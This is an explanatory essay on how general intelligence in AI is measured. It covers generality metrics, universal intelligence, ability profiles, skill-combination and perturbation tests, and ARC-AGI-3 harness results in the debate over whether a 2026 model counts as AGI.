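In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) keep generality and capability as two separate numbers. They base both on the difficulty of problems instead of dividing problems into skills. Any mind has limited resources, so it will fail at some level of difficulty. They call a system fully general if it succeeds at everything up to that level, even if the level is low.

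Let ψ(*h*) be the share of problems of difficulty *h* that a system solves. Its *capability*, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

The next step is to find the average difficulty, *H*, of its successes, counting each level of difficulty in proportion to the share solved:

*H* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* / Ψ

If a system solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond, the average difficulty of its successes is exactly Ψ/2, so 2*H* − Ψ is zero. Any other pattern with the same area has some of its successes further to the right, which makes 2*H* − Ψ positive. The *spread* measures this departure, and *generality* is its inverse:

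spread = √[ Ψ × (2*H* − Ψ) ]

generality = 1 / spread

For example, an agent that solves every problem up to difficulty 5 and none above it has a capability of 5, and the problems it solves have an average difficulty of 2.5. Its spread is √[5 × (5 − 5)] = 0, so its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half of the problems at every level up to 10 and none above it. Its capability is also 5, but the problems it solves have an average difficulty of 5, so its spread is √[5 × (10 − 5)] = 5 and its generality is 0.2.

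A third agent solves only the problems with difficulty between 5 and 10, and fails all the easier ones. To avoid infinite values, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also use a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1.

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 | 5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Solves half of everything up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
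| Solves only problems from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

Success on hard problems can still make up for failure on easy ones in the capability figure, but the generality figure shows when this has happened. The method also avoids some of the difficulty of listing skills, because a system that lacks ability in a whole subject will fail some easy problems, which lowers its generality even if nobody named that subject. But the test must include problems from the subject, so someone still has to choose the range of problems.

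Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the method to people, animals and AI programs:

- **Mazes.** The 496 human participants had an average normalised generality of 0.31. About 13% scored below zero, meaning that they did relatively badly on the easier mazes.
- **Letter series.** The test-taker has to continue or complete a sequence of letters. The 48 people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were highly capable but less general than most people, since they solved some hard series and missed easy ones with a different kind of pattern.
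- **Recognising objects in distorted images.** People were the most capable and the most general, followed by one of six kinds of neural network. On the easiest images, people and macaque monkeys were always right more than 60% of the time, while none of the networks was so consistent.
- **Remembering smells.** Ten rats had to tell a new odour from ones they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours in a session. The number of odours to remember made little difference to most rats' success, so their generality was low.

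On another test, set in a simple simulated environment, machines were more general than people. Greater capability did not usually come with less generality. The two were almost unrelated in the mazes (a correlation of 0.03) and tended to rise together in the letter series (0.36).

The AI programs in these experiments are old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. A bigger limitation is that each test covers a narrow field. Someone who solves every maze up to a certain difficulty is consistent at mazes, which isn't what people usually mean by general intelligence. To measure general intelligence, a tester would have to rate the difficulty of mazes, contracts and conversations on one scale.

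Even in a single field, the choice of difficulty scale can change which program ranks as most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When they judged a flower's difficulty by how many similar flowers belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they judged it by how many questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general was a support vector machine.

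### Every computable environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing a list of tasks by including every environment that a computer could simulate. In their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*, an agent acts in an environment, observes the results and receives rewards. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of how well it does in all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and μ is an environment. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20.

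The formula combines breadth and proficiency: an agent scores higher by doing well in more environments and by doing better in each. But because the score is a sum, an agent could make up for failure in many complex environments by doing slightly better in a few simple ones.

Like Chollet's measure, Υ is impossible to calculate exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. A tester would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that run for a very long time and may never produce a result. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Testers can only approximate Υ, for example by trying an agent in a sample of fairly simple environments.

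A more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula needs a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that determines what each program means. In a toy case with two environments, agent P earns a reward of 1 in *a* and 0 in *b*, while agent Q earns 0.2 in *a* and 1 in *b*. On one machine *a* takes 2 bits and *b* takes 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On another machine the lengths are reversed, so P scores higher than Q on the first machine and lower on the second.

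| Reference machine | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| *a* is simpler | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| *b* is simpler | 0.06 | 0.26 |

The lengths on any two such machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. This is enough for many theoretical purposes but not for ranking agents, because a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that, for any policy that a computer can carry out, some reference machine makes it look almost as intelligent as possible. On that machine, the simplest environments punish any departure from the policy forever. The same method can give AIXI, the ideal agent designed to maximise Υ on one machine, close to the lowest possible score on another.

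These machines are contrived, and an ordinary programming language would probably give more sensible rankings. But no one has found an agreed way to decide which machine is the natural one. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore still depends on a choice of tasks, which is harder to see because it is made through the choice of reference machine.

### Profiles instead of totals

One alternative is to keep the scores separate. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate both questions and AI models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it.

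Each scale runs from 0, meaning that a question makes no demand of that kind, to "5+". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same scales, explains the levels as what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly. For example, suppose Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it may be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

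Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The rated collection is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". On a sample of the questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues set aside the questions that demand more on another scale. They then plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. One large version of Meta's Llama had an ability of 4.3 for natural science.

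Unlike an average, this figure doesn't depend much on the mix of easy and hard questions. The Llama model answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating every level 5 question 500 times would lower its average to below 40% but wouldn't change its success rate at each level, so its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike the results of factor analysis, an ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

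The profile can explain results that look contradictory. In the version published in *Nature* under the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) discuss a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. Its scores on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning ranged from 13.3% to 90.5%. GSM8K, where it scored highest, typically demands only levels 0 to 2 on those scales, while the hardest test demands about 4 or 5. The model scored lower on GPQA (59.1%) than on a test with harder reasoning (61.8%) because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

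This approach assesses separately for each task whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A model with level 2 of an ability will probably fail a task that needs level 4, however strong its other abilities are, but the weakness doesn't matter on tasks that don't need that ability.

### How well the demand levels predict success

If the scales describe something real, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using only the 18 demand levels and a measure of how easy each question was to guess. They scored each predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. This score, called AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

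| Questions to predict | Predictor using demand levels | Language model trained on the questions' text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | fell much further |

The predictor matched its rival on familiar tasks and did slightly better on new ones, although it took four seconds to train and the rival took 300 hours on a graphics processor. The result for new benchmarks is more impressive, but a score of 0.75 still leaves many mistakes, and the predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, gives an accuracy of about 88%. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions that were correct.

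These results support the demand levels more directly than the ability profiles, because the predictor learned from each model's past successes and failures without using the 18 abilities in the model's profile. Prediction also doesn't seem to need all 18 scales, since Zhou and colleagues found that six did about as well. The battery contains only text, and about 300 of its questions are suitable for measuring how well a model understands other minds, which is a small number. It also had too few very hard questions to test the strongest of the 15 models properly, and much stronger models have appeared since.

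### What a profile gives up

Profiles don't always show which of two systems is more general, because each may be better on some scales. This is true of several models in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Large models tend to know more, while smaller reasoning models can be better at logic. If two evenly matched systems had unrelated scores on 18 scales, one would beat the other on all of them only about once in 131,000 comparisons. Real scores are related, so this happens more often, but many pairs will have no overall winner.

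A profile also makes selective advertising easier. A company can quote only the scales on which its model leads, whereas a total at least includes the bad results.

Deciding whether a system is an AGI still requires a minimum for each scale, or a rule for how far strength on one scale can make up for weakness on another. A hospital choosing an assistant can base either on what the work requires, and may insist on reliable memory while caring little about spatial reasoning. This is much harder for general intelligence because nobody has specified what work the system must do.

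## Whether broad skill brings the ability to solve new problems

Since nobody can list everything a general intelligence has to do, testers judge a system by the skills they can list. This method is enough only if a system with broad skill can also handle problems that aren't on the list. The imaginary systems C and D had the same scores on ten skills, but only D solved unfamiliar problems. The main question is whether real systems can differ in the same way.

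One hypothesis, which can be called *coverage*, is that broad enough training leaves few problems that are new to a system, so it seldom has to improvise. A second, *combination*, is that a system can put known skills together in ways it has never seen, so each skill it gains lets it solve many more new problems. A third is that solving new problems is a *separate ability*, which a system may lack however many skills it has.

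In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Language models train only to predict the next word, but doing this well takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. The AI researcher Joscha Bach instead thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would still learn and reason better.

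The hypotheses predict different failures. If a system succeeds because of coverage, it should do worse on problems further from its training. If it succeeds by combining parts, distance from training should matter less than whether it has the necessary parts. If the ability to solve new problems is separate from skill, two systems with equal skills could differ greatly on new problems. All three hypotheses could be partly true.

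### Combining known skills

Skill-Mix, a test that researchers from Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, measures how well a model can combine skills in writing. The tester picks a few skills at random from a list and asks the model for a short text that shows all of them. For example, the model might have to write three sentences about gardening that contain a metaphor, a red herring, an appeal to authority and a self-serving excuse. Language models grade the results, and people check some of the grades.

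With 100 skills taken four at a time, the number of possible combinations is:

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225

Choosing five skills at a time gives more than 75 million combinations. The researchers argued that training data could not have included most of them. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, and they took this as a sign that it was combining skills in ways it had not seen.

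Besides having many possible combinations, the skills have to be rare, because models train on trillions of words and could otherwise have seen many of the combinations. If each of four skills appears in one passage in 1,000, independently of the others, all four appear together in one passage in a trillion. A collection of 10 billion passages would have only about a 1% chance of containing one. But if each skill appears in one passage in ten, the same collection would contain about a million examples.

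A 2024 follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained small models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models became better at combining four or five skills, and at combining skills left out of the training. A model therefore seems able to learn how to combine skills and then apply that ability more widely, which is good evidence against coverage as the whole explanation.

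However, Skill-Mix prompts specify which skills the model should use. Working out which skills to use is often the hardest part of solving an unfamiliar problem. A carpenter may be able to plane wood, fit hinges and level a frame, but still not see which of these will fix a door that sticks only in winter.

### Familiar problems with a change

Altering a well-known problem can show whether a system keeps using the usual method when it no longer applies. Five people can sit in a row in 120 different orders. If they sit at a round table and only their positions relative to each other matter, the answer is 24. The two questions look almost the same, so a student who has only memorised the method for rows will get the second one wrong.

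*MATH-Perturb* (2025) rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in a widely used set of competition questions. Each problem got a simple version that the original method still solved and a hard version that needed a different method. On the hard versions, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some errors occurred because models applied the original method without checking whether it still worked.

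Such a fall doesn't measure recall precisely, because the altered problems were also harder. A fairer comparison would use new problems that people find as hard as the originals. The falls were also far from total, so the models were not simply repeating memorised solutions. Both models are now old, so the result is better evidence about the testing method than about current systems.

### The ARC-AGI record

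The problems in the ARC-AGI tests are newer to the solver than altered problems are, since every puzzle or game has its own rules. AI systems have become better at these tests very quickly.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 (grid puzzles) | ARC-AGI-3 (games without instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
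| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | 62.7% |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the organisers' standard harness. The best launch score, 0.50%, is from a later revision of their paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported the original figures, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%.

Ordinary people can do both tests. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. But an average person doesn't score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The score depends on the square of a player's efficiency, which at launch was measured against the second-best of ten first-time players. Someone who always took 44% more actions than that player would score 48% (1/1.44²). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the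 ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) also estimated an average of 48% for human testers on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but if it is roughly right, a score of 62.7% is not obviously below the human average.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results are evidence against the view that broad skill is enough to solve new problems. It was among the best models and had almost mastered the grid puzzles, but it scored 7.8% when the puzzles were turned into games. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto asked how a model that was "playing around with Erdős problems" could fail at games that people beat with reasonable ease. The low score was partly due to the harness used to run the model.

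### What the harness adds

The standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol still had a record of recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

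When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses. In the standard one, the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning state and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
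| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement. Astra also scores much higher when both models have OpenAI's memory features, with 99.9% to Sol's 38.3%, although Astra's score comes from the semi-private games and Sol's from the public ones.

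The adapter gives the model a place to keep notes but doesn't contain the rules of the games. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, far more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. This suggests that it did worse in the standard harness mostly because it lost track of what it had already found out. The ability to work out a new game therefore seems to lie in the model, but retaining what it has worked out depends heavily on the software around it.

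Other harnesses effectively contain the answers. With a harness that people had built by hand for a game they knew, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The first score mainly reflected the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. François Chollet makes a similar distinction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that developers built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

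The lower score still matters because deciding what to write down is part of solving a long problem, and a person with a blank notebook would usually do it sensibly. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. By that standard, Astra has a weakness in managing its own memory, though not in discovering rules.

With the adapter, Astra also needed little experience. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if it covered all 55 semi-private games, while the human testers cost about $13 a game.

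### General improvement or training for the format

Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of game. Opus 5 was the first Claude model Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, rewarding it for exploring and discovering rules, without seeing the test itself. Anthropic has not explained the improvement.

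Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, provides an independent check on the ARC-AGI-3 results. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks training on a genre of puzzle would be expected to produce this pattern.

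Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a weak result in one unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by a smaller amount.

The likeliest explanation is a mixture of training for the format, which would explain why the ARC-AGI-3 score rose so much faster, and some general improvement, which would explain why scores rose on Witness at all. Training for a format isn't cheating in the way that memorising answers is, because a model that learns a genre still has to work out the rules of each new game. This is a fairly broad form of generalisation, but it isn't evidence that the model would cope with a different genre.

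Astra also came out after the format was public, so the same doubt applies to it, and its scores on familiar skills make that doubt harder to dismiss. Astra scored 61 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's broad Intelligence Index, the same as Sol, according to TNW. It got worse at some kinds of work, including banking support and reasoning over long texts. Sol and Astra therefore look a little like C and D, with similar overall skill but very different results on unfamiliar games.

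This is consistent with a separate ability, but also with training for one format, since either could raise the ARC-AGI-3 score without changing the index score. Artificial Analysis soon replaced the index with a version that had harder tasks and more private ones, and Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the 7 September table. If the old index was full of tests that were easy for both models, it could have hidden a real difference in skill.

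### Problems nobody had solved

If no person has solved a problem, its solution can't be in a model's training data, unless it went unnoticed in an old paper. Unsolved mathematics problems are therefore unusually good tests of whether a model can solve new problems. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 of the many unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. In a run that gave each model a fixed budget, Astra solved two and the other models solved none.

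Even two solutions are evidence that Astra does more than retrieve what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence of how much better it is than its rivals. If Astra and one other model were equally good and solved two problems between them, Astra would get both by chance about one time in four. The low success rate isn't a sign of weakness, since mathematicians had failed at all 68 problems.

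OpenAI's claim that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, is more striking but harder to interpret. The same model scored 7.8% on the games. If one ability to solve new problems explained both results, they should have been closer. The discarded reasoning accounts for part of the gap, but even with better memory Sol scored 38.3%, below OpenAI's estimate for an average person, who could not prove the conjecture.

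A more natural explanation is that solving new problems draws heavily on knowledge. Sol has absorbed far more mathematics than any person and can combine known techniques in new ways, but it has less to combine when it plays an unfamiliar game. People have the opposite advantage because they have spent their lives exploring objects and spaces. If so, combining existing knowledge would be an important part of solving new problems, and "novel problem" would cover several kinds of difficulty, some of which a system may handle better than others.

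### The dispute over Astra

On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that Astra might come to mark the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X without qualification that "AGI has arrived".

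Huang sold the chips for Astra but did not build it. TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the announcement. Huang clearly did, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the claim false.

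A bigger problem is that the two men's claims are unclear. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, found that neither statement gave a definition, test or threshold. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said the single moment everyone would recognise had never come.

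Brockman was clearer about memory. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning, he replied that whether a system stores memories in its parameters or writes them on a scratchpad is a detail. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. This is a defensible view of the whole system, and it favours the 99.9% figure over the 62.7%. But it also makes the claim that Astra is AGI depend on the harness, so the claim applies only to Astra together with certain software.

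The strongest support for the claim that Astra is AGI came from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by ARC Prize. ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures a very specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

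In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance. While playing, Astra writes compact notes, much like algebra, that record where objects are and how they interact. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this sort, and he felt vindicated. He thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected many failures in open-ended tasks. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he said after Huang's post that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate, and that Astra does not meet conventional definitions.

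### Which definitions would admit Astra

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. For some of the oldest, such as Turing's imitation game, the Society used evidence from earlier GPT models instead of Astra. It also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. For example, within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

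The definitions in earlier sections lead to three kinds of verdict. Astra easily meets some of them because their standards are low. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* uses one such definition, in which the first stage, "competent AGI", works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. That category may help a business plan what to buy, but a system confined to one domain is close to what the founders of the field called narrow AI.

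| Definition or test | Would it admit Astra? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's general models | Yes | they admitted the leading models of 2023 |
| "Emerging AGI" in the DeepMind levels | Yes | ChatGPT was already at this level in 2023 |
| Forrester's "competent AGI" | Yes | it allows a single domain and close supervision |
| "Competent AGI" in the DeepMind levels | Not enough data | it needs a comparison with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks |
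| OpenAI's charter | Not enough data | nobody has shown that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Not enough data | it needs results from a large sample of people on the same tasks |
| Chollet's formula | Not enough data | outsiders don't know what was in the training |
| The Marcus–Brundage tasks | Not yet | Astra would need eight successes that satisfy the judges |
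| An AGI Score of 100% | Probably not | one failed ability is enough to miss the total |
| The coffee test and Nilsson's jobs | No | a language model can't do the manual work by itself |

Surprisingly, OpenAI's own definition is among those that lack data. OpenAI has a test of paid professional work, GDPval, but EconoTimes (2026) reports that the company gave no GDPval score for Astra. The launch figures included scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Without scores from people in the relevant jobs, neither shows whether Astra outperforms them.

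A model's AGI Score can depend heavily on the choice of test. Full marks require a hallucination rate below 5%. OpenAI's launch post listed Astra's rate as 4.2%, but for part of the day it listed 2%. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis measured 51% on its own knowledge test, down from 92%. The two tests use different questions and probably count errors differently, so neither result establishes what Astra would score on the required test. It is also unclear whether a scratchpad would earn Astra the points for long-term memory.

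The definitions that count Astra as generally intelligent would do so even without the ARC-AGI-3 result, since they would also count much weaker models. The definitions that give the most weight to solving new problems are among those that can't be applied for lack of data. Brockman and Huang may have been right by some definition when they claimed general intelligence, but their new evidence concerned only part of it.

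A later model suggests that the missing part matters. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, and the benchmarks he lists from OpenAI's announcement don't include ARC-AGI-3. But it fits Marcus's prediction. A system can find out whether it has won a game, but with an office request such as "tidy up this report", it has to guess what would count as success.

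### Evidence that would settle the question

A better test of the three hypotheses needs unpublished tasks in formats that developers have not had time to train for. Results on the first day of a new format are therefore more informative than results six months later. ARC-AGI-3 provided such first-day results in March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1%, but the test harness's poor memory makes those scores hard to interpret. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation for its next version. Testers should run these both with and without each developer's memory features from the day they are released.

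Researchers would also need to know what the models had trained on. A developer that wants to keep its data secret could let an independent auditor search it for material very similar to the test tasks. The auditor could then group the tasks by how similar the closest match was. If success rates fall steeply as the matches become less similar, then having trained on similar material explains most of the models' success.

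Researchers could get the cleanest evidence by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of game, with the same total amount of practice. They would then test the copies on private games, some that combine familiar rules in new ways and some with a rule that appeared in none of the training. If models solve new problems by combining skills they already have, the broadly trained copies should do much better on the new combinations. If those copies also do better when a rule is entirely new, broad training has given them more than skills to combine. If another change, such as a different training method, improves results on the new rules without adding any skills, the ability to solve new problems is at least partly separate from breadth of skill.

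Finally, researchers have to measure breadth of skill and the ability to solve new problems on the same models, with the same harness and at the same time. Sol and Astra are only two models, and the comparison between them rests on an index that its makers replaced within days. With 30 or 40 models, researchers could see how often systems like C occur. If such systems are rare across several unfamiliar formats, a long list of familiar skills would be a reasonable substitute for a test of new problems. If they are common, researchers would still need that test, however long the list.
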